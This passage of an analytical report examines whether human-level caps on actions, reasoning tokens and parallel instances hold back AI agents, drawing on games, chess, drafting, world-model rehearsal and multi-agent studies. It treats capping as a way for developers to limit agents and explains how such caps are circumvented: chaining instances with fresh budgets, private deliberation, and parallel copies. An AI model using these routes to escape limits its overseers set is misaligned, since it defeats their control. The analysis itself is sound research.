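Scores then rose quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one action to the next (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the same kind of software (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

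With the software that preserved its reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A budget equal to the median person's count would therefore have constrained it on at most about 4% of levels. In the standard version, Astra's visible notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its next several actions in a compact shorthand, which suggests that it saved actions by working out sequences before carrying them out.

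ARC Prize's testers found that once a leading model learned how a game worked, it generally needed about as many actions as a person. Brute-force programs still use far more. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models learned to finish the games.

### Limiting the reasoning behind each action

A developer could respond by limiting how much a model reasons between actions. Model providers offer a reasoning-effort setting that roughly does this, and ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of it. The table shows the scores with both kinds of software, and the total cost of testing with the software that preserved reasoning.

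| Reasoning effort | Score, standard software | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard software, which carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to keep, a lower reasoning-effort setting usually led to a much lower score. When the software preserved the reasoning itself, the setting hardly affected the score, and lower effort cost more in total. The setting influences how much a model thinks at each step but doesn't limit the whole run, so a developer who wanted to restrict Astra's thinking would need to cap the total number of tokens.

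GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, depended even more on preserved reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it officially scored 7.8% on a test that discarded its reasoning after every action. An agent's score under a fixed number of actions therefore depends heavily on what it can retain from one action to the next.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that extra reasoning can partly replace experiments. They ran Claude Opus 5.0 on six of their problems with low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, and it got more out of its computing budget as it wrote more. They also built a version that had to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. At the speaking pace used earlier, a person would need nearly 16 hours to say that many tokens aloud.

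This version used the computing budget 1.38 times as effectively as the ordinary version at maximum effort, but cost 53% more. It often predicted an experiment's numerical result and listed conditions for abandoning the experiment early, and it searched the research literature more widely. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. But the rise across all four versions suggests that an agent with few experiments and plenty of tokens can get more out of each experiment.

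### When does a human-level budget hold an agent back?

Suppose a person needs *h* actions to reach some result and an agent needs *a*. If *a* is larger than *h*, a budget of *h* actions stops the agent before it gets there. If *a* is smaller, the agent has *h* − *a* actions left to check or improve its work. A human-level budget therefore holds back agents that waste actions, but it still lets more efficient agents outperform people.

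In 2025, *OSWorld-Human* compared 16 computer-use agents with human solutions to the same tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as editing a document or changing a setting. Even the highest-scoring agents took at least 1.4 times as many steps as necessary. A budget equal to the human step count would have cut many of their runs short.

| Task | What the budget counts | Agent | Agent compared with people | Effect of a human-level budget |
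|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | Steps | Best agents of 2025 | At least 1.4 times as many steps as necessary | Holds the agent back |
| AI research | Computing time | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert | Leaves them roughly level |
| AI research | Computing time | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert | Leaves the agent ahead |
| Unfamiliar games | Actions | GPT-6 Astra | 52% fewer actions than the median person | Leaves the agent ahead |

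The human standards in the table differ a great deal. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of several specialists, while ARC Prize used the median member of the public who finished a level. An agent that beats the median player might still need more actions than an expert.

The on-off pattern in ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that a human-level budget may seldom decide the outcome, because extra actions do little for a model that has misunderstood a game and are unnecessary once it has understood it. The budget matters most for an agent that would eventually succeed but takes longer than a person, as the desktop agents did. This was rarely the case for AlphaStar, since halving its allowance barely changed its rating.

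On the tasks where agents now use a budget better than people, results come back quickly and it is clear whether they are good. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. TasteVal's problems had fast, accurate scores, and Opus 5.0 seemed to lose about half its efficiency without them.

Models appear weaker at deciding which problems are worth working on, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not test. Anthropic built a benchmark, also called TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It asks models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% with maximum reasoning effort and 48% with low effort, and guessing would score about 50%. The benchmark sets no budget, but an agent that picks poor projects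 will use up its experiments on them, however well it designs each one.

Agents are moving quickly from wasting actions to saving them. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and about every three months since then. The quality of the models' final results with the full 40 hours has improved more slowly and steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months. Recent models have therefore improved most in how quickly they reach a good result, the ability that matters most on a small budget.

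A cap that keeps an agent at human-level results can become too loose within months. To keep Opus 5.5 level with the best experts on TasteVal, a developer would have to limit it to about 17 hours of computing for every 40 hours the experts work. If the recent trend continued, a model released three months later would need a limit of about 9 hours. Even then, the limit would be right only on average, and would be far too strict for some problems and far too loose for others.

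## What can an agent search through before it acts?

A cap on outward actions does not limit how much an agent computes between them. This computation includes reasoning text, discarded drafts and rehearsals on a copy of the task. The railway researcher can open only 30 pages, but in eight hours it could write about 1.4 million tokens of private reasoning, enough for 700 complete drafts of its 1,500-word history.

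### One move each

Chess has a strict action cap of one move per turn, but players can consider as many positions as they have time for. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could examine 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. The American Physical Society puts Kasparov's speed at about three. In three minutes, the computer could therefore examine 36 billion positions, and Kasparov about 540.

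Chess programs get stronger as they examine more positions, but the gains shrink. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports on more than 110,000 games in which programs could examine only a fixed number of positions per move. Stockfish 13, then the strongest program, needed fewer than 1,000 to beat a good club player and fewer than 100,000 to match a top human. Each further doubling added less strength, and by 256 million positions the gains had almost stopped.

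Leela Chess Zero, a program whose neural network learned by playing against itself, needed far less search. It had an Elo rating above 2,200 when it examined one position per move, and about 3,000 when it examined 100. These ratings are approximate because the test linked them to the human scale through an older program, but they suggest Leela would beat every human player even if it examined no more positions than Kasparov did.

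Leela needs so little search because its network is good at picking which moves to search. The same was true of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that inspired it. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero convincingly won a match against Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

Strong human players also depend on judgement. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes early research by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that players of different skill levels hardly differed in how deeply or widely they searched, but that better players noticed good moves sooner. Searching still helps. *Intuition in chess* cites an experiment in which players of all levels tended to choose better moves in complex positions when they had more time.

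### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (better known by its earlier title, "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search"), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much chess skill remains without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in each position, about 15 billion scores in total. They then trained a neural network to predict those scores. During a game, the network scores each legal move once, and the program plays the highest-scoring move without working through the opponent's replies.

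The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people resign lost positions that it might have failed to win. When its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, it also used Stockfish's search to avoid drifting between winning plans.

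The team also ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela played with and without search. The ratings compare the programs with each other and are not on the scale used for human players.

| Network | Chooses a move directly | Judges the position after each legal move | Searches with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Under the usual chess rating formula, AlphaZero with search would score about 98% against its own network choosing moves without search, and Leela would score about 96% against its own. Removing search makes a program much weaker, but it can still be strong by human standards. A newer Leela network plays at grandmaster level even without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

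### Longer reasoning

A language-model agent searches mostly by writing text, which works poorly for chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning about moves in text. But an agent that can run programs could start a chess engine with a single tool call.

For most tasks no such engine exists, and the simplest form of search is to reason for longer before acting. The first stretch of reasoning usually helps most. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a test on multiple-choice questions, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. Raising the reasoning allowance from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.5 and 2.1 points across four model families, partly because the models used only a small share of the larger allowance. *The Reasoning Tax*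 (2026) even found that some models scored lower at maximum reasoning effort than at the next setting down.

### Fifty drafts

An agent can also make many separate attempts and submit one. Suppose each draft has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. One draft fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *N* drafts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

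1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each draft independently has a 5% chance of being right and the agent writes 50 drafts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. If the agent then submits one answer, a cap that counts only submitted answers treats all of this work as one action.

The formula overstates the benefit when some problems are much harder than others. A model that always solves 5% of problems and never solves the rest also has an average success rate of 0.05, but 50 drafts would not help it. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama 3 model solved competition-style maths problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply a 96% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

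Drafting can still bring large gains. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repair faults in real software projects. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one passed the project's tests for 56% of the faults, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but the experiment shows how much a weak model can gain from repeated attempts.

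Each of those attempts was a complete run in which the agent read and edited files. The agent could make 250 of them because it worked on copies of the software, where a failed attempt did no harm. Every attempt would have counted toward a cap on all tool calls, but only the submitted one would have counted toward a cap on changes to the real project.

### Recognising the right draft

A right answer among 50 drafts is useful only if the agent can tell which one it is. The software faults came with tests to check each draft, but maths problems usually do not. Brown and colleagues increased the number of drafts from 100 to 10,000 on 128 maths problems, and the share with at least one correct draft rose from 83% to 98%. They then chose one answer per problem, by taking the most common or by using a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest gain from either method in the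 share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Iyengar's formula shows what an imperfect checker does to the result. Suppose the checker accepts a correct draft with probability *τ* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and the agent submits one of the accepted drafts at random. A new draft is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *τp*. It is accepted, whether correct or not, with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). The chance of submitting a correct answer is:

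*S<sub>N</sub>* = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

The first factor is the share of accepted drafts that are correct. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one draft, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. More drafts raise only the second factor, so the first sets a ceiling on success. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with *p* = 0.05 and a checker that accepts every correct draft.

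| Wrong drafts accepted | Success with 50 drafts | Ceiling with unlimited drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 80% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |

A checker that accepts one in 20 wrong drafts cuts the success rate almost in half, because wrong drafts are 19 times as common as correct ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a ceiling in programming. They used one set of tests to choose programs and a more thorough set to check whether they worked. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote. When faulty programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because faulty programs are more likely to pass the first set of tests on problems that take many attempts.

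Asking several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed eight language models' verdicts on maths answers and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On graduate-level science questions, where majority voting rejected more of the wrong answers, nine verdicts raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

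A checker can also become less reliable as the model improves. Iyengar found that standard programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of them have mistakes subtle enough to pass.

The railway researcher has no tests to run on its history, but it can compare each draft with the pages it has opened, which would catch a date it copied wrongly. If the page gives the wrong date, all 700 drafts may repeat it and pass the check.

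### Rehearsing an action

An agent can also test an action before taking it. To rename the 500 files, it could copy the folder, run its program on the copy, fix any mistakes and then run the program once on the real files. The testing would count toward a cap on tool calls but not toward a cap on changes to the real folder.

An agent that has no copy of its environment can search through a predictive model of it instead. *R-WoM* (2025) describes this method for agents that operate a computer. The agent proposes several actions, the model estimates what would happen over the next few steps after each, and the agent carries out the most promising one. This is most useful for actions that are hard to undo. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that the computation required grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With five options at every step, an agent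 has 25 sequences to compare two steps ahead and 625 four steps ahead.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from rehearsing actions when the predictions are perfect. They gave nine models an exact copy of the environment in four kinds of task, including a puzzle about pushing boxes and a simulated robot arm. The models could try any action on the copy before taking it. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 47% to 48% and GPT-5 mini's from 41% to 43%. One model's average stayed the same, and the other six did worse.

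The models often failed to use the copy, or used it badly. GPT-5 tried it in only about a fifth of the tasks. Other runs planned repeatedly without making progress. When the researchers required every model to rehearse in the copy, average performance fell on all four kinds of task. Rehearsal helped GPT-5 most where a wrong move can ruin the attempt. With the copy, GPT-5 solved 14% of the box puzzles instead of 6%, and reached its goal on a slippery-ice grid 89% of the time instead of 77%.

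These models date from 2025 or earlier, were not trained to use the copy, and did not include Claude or Gemini. Later agents may do better, and developers now have more ways to train them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including web pages, search engines and command lines. Agents trained in its simulations improved on two benchmarks.

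### Facts that thinking cannot supply

Search works so well in chess because the whole position is visible and the rules determine what each move does. But if the model researching the railway did not learn the architect's date of death in training and has not read it since, no amount of reasoning will produce the date.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, state this limit in terms of information. Let *A* be a fact that nobody could work out from the question, *M* the trained model and *Y* its answer. Reasoning only processes what is already in the model, so the answer cannot contain more information about the fact than the model does:

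*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

One study tested 14 models on factual questions without giving them access to outside sources. For most of them, longer reasoning brought no consistent improvement. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost the same accuracy.

Longer reasoning also made some models guess more often. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, the share of questions it answered wrongly on one benchmark rose by more than 15 percentage points. Another model first suggested that a scientist had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up giving the wrong year with fairly high confidence. An agent that has run out of page views might make up the architect's date in the same way.

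In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) directly compared thinking with acting. Their agent, built on the small model Gemma 3 12B, completed about 23% of its tasks on copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. When the researchers told it to check again each time it reported that it had finished, it took more steps and completed at least 28%. Spending a similar number of tokens on longer reasoning at each step, or on choosing among several proposed actions, raised the completion rate by less than 3 percentage points.

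The comparison used only 62 tasks, so five points is about three more tasks completed. But the agent's behaviour supports the explanation that new information made the difference. In one task, the agent saw the right address on the screen and reported the task complete. When it checked again, it found that it was supposed to change the address, and it clicked the button.

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) shows the same limit in stronger models. In its maze experiment, agents had to flip a switch to discover what it did. An agent that never flipped it had no evidence of its effect to reason from, and turning on extended reasoning raised the number of mazes solved only from 27 to 30 out of 45.

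Thinking still helps an agent decide which facts to look for. When Shen and colleagues had their agent act without writing any reasoning first, it completed only 15% of the tasks. Thinking therefore saves actions when an agent already has the facts and must work out what follows from them, or when it must choose the most informative page to open, but it cannot make up for having too few page views to find a fact.

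### Would a cap on reasoning tokens help?

A developer could limit deliberation directly by capping reasoning tokens. For the railway researcher, a cap based on speaking pace would be about 100,000 tokens a day, which would rule out 700 drafts but allow 50. To stop the agent from comparing drafts at all, the cap would have to be around 2,000 or 3,000 tokens, which would leave almost none for thinking about the 67,500 words it may read.

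As with GPT-6 Astra in the puzzle games, the cap would have to cover the whole run, not just each step. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) found that an agent's earlier reasoning often supports its later actions.

How much a cap reduces accuracy depends on the difficulty of the task. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that a limit of 256 thinking tokens made almost no difference on two sets of routine maths problems. On problems from AIME, a demanding school competition, accuracy never levelled off as the limit rose. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut off the reasoning of six models at limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell substantially as the limit tightened, but models that normally reasoned briefly lost less. A model trained to work under a cap might learn to reason more briefly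 and recover some of the lost accuracy.

Some of the damage from a tight token cap can come from cutting the model off before it states its answer, rather than from weakening its reasoning. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising a limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. A developer who uses a cap to make an agent less capable might instead get one that stops mid-sentence.

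A cap can also make an agent less careful, because checking a draft and rehearsing an irreversible action both use tokens. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, found that runs with too little reasoning consistently had wrong or incomplete answers, though this does not prove that the shortage caused the failures. Agents may also think less when they have more reason to reconsider. In the maze experiment, Claude typically wrote 579 tokens of thought after a move that made progress but only 234 after a move that changed nothing.

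A cap also does not make the pattern of a model's effort more human. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two open models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The setting did not change how closely the number of tokens they used on different problems matched the effort those problems required from people.

Some deliberation would not be counted. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes agents that replace written reasoning with extra rounds of internal computation before each action. To include these rounds, a developer would have to limit the computation itself.

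Even a complete limit on deliberation would not remove the skill a model gained in training. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on school maths problems. With its reasoning mode off and a limit of 256 tokens, the model solved 87% of them, using 147 tokens on average. With reasoning on and a limit of 512 tokens, it solved only about 65%, because the reasoning and the answer had to fit within the same limit.

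The chess network gained its skill by learning to approximate Stockfish's analysis of the training positions. That analysis would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The network writes no reasoning during a game, so a cap on reasoning tokens would not affect its play.

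## What do parallel instances add when each one is capped?

A cap on one instance does not limit how many instances a user runs. If each of *n* instances can take *r* actions a minute, together they can take *n* × *r*. Budgets add up in the same way. Ten copies of the railway researcher, each with its own budget of 30 pages, can open 300 pages in a day, which would take one person about 47 hours to read.

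The number of parallel instances rarely mattered in games, because the rules fix the number of players, but nobody fixes the number of agents that can work on a research problem. One AlphaStar played each match, so the limit on the program was also the limit on its side. OpenAI's Dota 2 team could take up to 2,250 actions a minute, or 450 for each of its five heroes, but it faced a team of five people.

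### 10,000 agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that credit is in dispute because two mathematicians had been working on a similar breakthrough. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

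That makes 10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to match that. The figure is rough, because OpenAI moved many of the agents over from other problems partway through.

Agent-hours and human hours are not interchangeable, partly because agents write so fast. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens, or 41 a second for each agent if all 10,000 ran the whole time. Someone dictating at 160 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,100 years to produce that much text. But a mathematician does not put every thought into words, and many of the agents presumably repeated each other's work or followed ideas that failed.

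OpenAI's staff also steered the effort. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. They used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others.

If OpenAI had capped each agent at speaking pace, 3.6 tokens a second, the same 10,000 agents would have needed about six weeks to write 130 billion tokens. About 115,000 agents could have written them in 88 hours, but they would have produced the proof in that time only if the work could be divided among that many agents.

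### Work that must be done in order

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the most that parallel workers can speed up a task. Suppose a share *s* of the work has to be done in sequence, and *n* instances can divide the rest perfectly. The task then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n* of the time that one instance would need, so the speed-up is:

*S*(*n*) = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a tenth of the work is sequential, 100 instances finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 9.2 times as fast as one.

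| Sequential share | 10 instances | 100 instances | 10,000 instances | Unlimited instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The question about the railway architect's death is mostly sequential, because the agent has to find the architect's name before it can look for the date. Instances can do most of the work on a history of 100 stations in parallel, each researching a different station.

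A rate limit on each instance therefore has its greatest effect on sequential work. If the limit makes every instance ten times slower, 100 instances working together on the task with a 10% sequential share are slightly slower than one instance with no limit. Adding more instances would barely help.

An action budget is easier to get around than a rate limit. When one instance has used up its tool calls, it can write down what it found and hand the task to a new instance with a new budget. A long chain of dependent steps can continue this way as long as the user keeps starting new instances and the notes preserve what matters.

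### Copies that make the same mistakes

More instances can also improve an answer by averaging or voting, but this works poorly when they share the same errors. Suppose 100 instances each estimate how many passengers used the railway station in 1900. If the errors have the same variance *σ*<sup>2</sup> and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* estimates has variance:

*σ*<sup>2</sup> × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

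With independent errors, *ρ* is zero and the variance is *σ*<sup>2</sup>/*n*. Comparing the two gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally accurate:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 100 copies and an error correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent copies is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. A million copies would do hardly any better. The formula is Amdahl's law with the correlation *ρ* in place of the sequential fraction *s*, so shared error limits accuracy as sequential work limits speed.

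The correlation of 0.3 is only an example, and the true value varies with the task. People's errors are correlated too, especially if they studied the same subject or read the same books. But copies of one model share all their training, so their errors are likely to be more alike. Even different models often make the same mistake, as Iyengar found when eight of them checked maths answers.

Discussion between copies does not supply missing evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, states this in terms of information. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *X*<sub>shared</sub> the evidence that every agent has, and *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X*<sub>*K*</sub> any further evidence that individual agents hold. If the further evidence says nothing new about the answer, neither can *H*, the full record of the agents' messages:

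*I*(*Y*; *H* | *X*<sub>shared</sub>) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*K*</sub> | *X*<sub>shared</sub>) = 0

Talking can still help agents make better use of evidence they already have, as longer reasoning can, but it is more valuable when each agent has seen something different. Suppose three agents each hold one random binary digit, and the question is whether the sum of the digits is odd. Any two agents can only guess, but all three together can work out the answer. Similarly, under a cap on page views, ten railway researchers who each read 30 different pages may hold pieces of an answer that none of them could find alone.

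Discussion can also lead agents to abandon correct answers. Suppose each round of debate corrects a fraction *u* of the agents who were wrong and misleads a fraction *v* of those who were right. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, that share changes by (1 − *p*)*u* − *pv*, which is negative when *p* is above *u*/(*u* + *v*). If a round corrects 20% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, debate lowers accuracy when more than two-thirds of the agents are right. A group that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 76% after one round.

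Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares debate with voting using results from 14 combinations of models and tests. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But taking the most common answer the five agents gave before reading each other's raised it to 74.7%.

### When every agent brings its own budget

When each instance has its own cap, adding instances gives the group more total resources, and in several experiments this has helped a great deal. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and usually starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. For example, it could list the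 board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a task that a single agent failed because it searched for them one after another.

Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to using more tokens. In its analysis of the web research benchmark BrowseComp, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Its single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. The 90.2% gain therefore does not show that a group beats one agent with the same total budget. A token cap on each instance may still have little effect, since the user can replace the missing tokens by starting more instances.

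Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to divide work in this way. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, the model can direct up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls on one task. Divided equally, that is 15 calls per subagent, which a person could easily make in a day. A cap of 20 calls per instance would hardly affect this group.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) compares a group of parallel agents with a single agent. On BrowseComp, the group scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts, the group scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the group reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. However, a single agent that cleared out old text when its context window filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, so most of the group's advantage there may have come from having more room for text rather than from working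 together.

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) increased the number of agents in a group while keeping the same limit on action steps for every method. In their system, ScaleMAS, agents post short findings to a shared, searchable collection. Each search returns only a few results and ranks findings higher if other agents have built on them. No agent gives orders or has to read everything the others write.

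| Model | Task | One agent | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Finding facts in a large set of web documents | 38.1% | 65.3% with 16 agents |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Writing computer-checked proofs | 24.0% | 56.0% with 16 agents |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Finding planted contradictions in software manuals | 4.1% | 29.4% with 16 agents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The same, with more distracting text | 10.6% | 57.5% with 8 agents |

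The benefit of a group is clearest in finding contradictions, because two conflicting passages may be in different documents and one agent seldom reads both. The researchers designed this task to reward combining information, so the gain is probably larger than it would be on ordinary work. In software repair, increasing the group beyond eight agents brought no further improvement.

Agents that worked in parallel without communicating also improved as their number grew, but always scored below ScaleMAS. Two other designs, in which every agent received all of the group's output, gained little on the document searches and sometimes got worse with more agents. With Qwen3.5-9B, neither design found more than 7% of the contradictions. With the same model, eight ScaleMAS agents answered 60% of the web-document questions for about 20 million tokens each, while 16 agents with a shared context answered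 26% for a similar amount.

### When the group shares one budget

Results are much less favourable when a group has to divide the budget of a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. It compared one agent with four kinds of group: agents that worked separately, agents that discussed their work, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. The single agent and each group had the same limit on total rounds of work, so each member of a group had fewer rounds than the agent working alone.

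| Task | Change from one agent, worst group | Change from one agent, best group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, the score rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with several agents under a coordinator, a relative increase of 81%, because the agents could examine regulatory filings, news and other evidence separately. In Minecraft, the score fell from 56.8% with one agent to 17.0% with several working independently, a relative decrease of 70%.

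One of the Minecraft tasks was to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a group with a coordinator, one agent was assigned to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting job was necessary. The group spent much of its budget on messages about work that did not need dividing.

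Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. A strict cap may therefore make groups more attractive by pushing a single agent's score below that level. But the team's full statistical model accounted for only 37% of the variation in performance, and the software and command-line tests used just 20 tasks for each combination of language model and design.

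Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reached a similar conclusion from nine published studies. Many had compared a group with one quick answer from a single model. Of 123 such comparisons that the group won, 53 became ties or losses when the single model could answer several times. The groups scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that were given repeated answers or a matched budget.

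The tokens agents use to read one another's messages help to explain this. Suppose five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. If the question and instructions make up half of the tokens used for an ordinary answer, this two-round debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. Under a shared token cap, the user has to choose between one debate and a vote among 20 separate answers.

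### The cost of working together

A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Eight agents make 28 pairs, 32 make 496, and 10,000 make about 50 million. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, or about one for every 18 pairs, so a group that large can evidently function even if most pairs never exchange a message.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total token use rose with each increase in group size. The comparison measured token use, not the quality of the applications.

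Agents can also undo each other's work. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), two agents each received one requirement for the same piece of software. When the requirements contradicted each other and the agents worked in parallel, Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both 16% of the time. When the second agent started from the first one's finished work, it satisfied both 54% of the time with about the same number of tokens. Giving each agent another turn used more tokens and didn't clearly improve the results.

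Even when agents had access to the tests used for grading, two working in parallel succeeded on only 38% of the contradictory tasks, compared with 98% for one agent that knew both requirements. Each parallel agent could check its own code, but neither knew what the other was trying to do.

Teams do especially badly when their members have to be in the same place at the same time. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) includes a task in which agents gather resources, develop technology, meet at a building site and build together. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7% of the possible reward for construction, and no other language model earned more than 2%.

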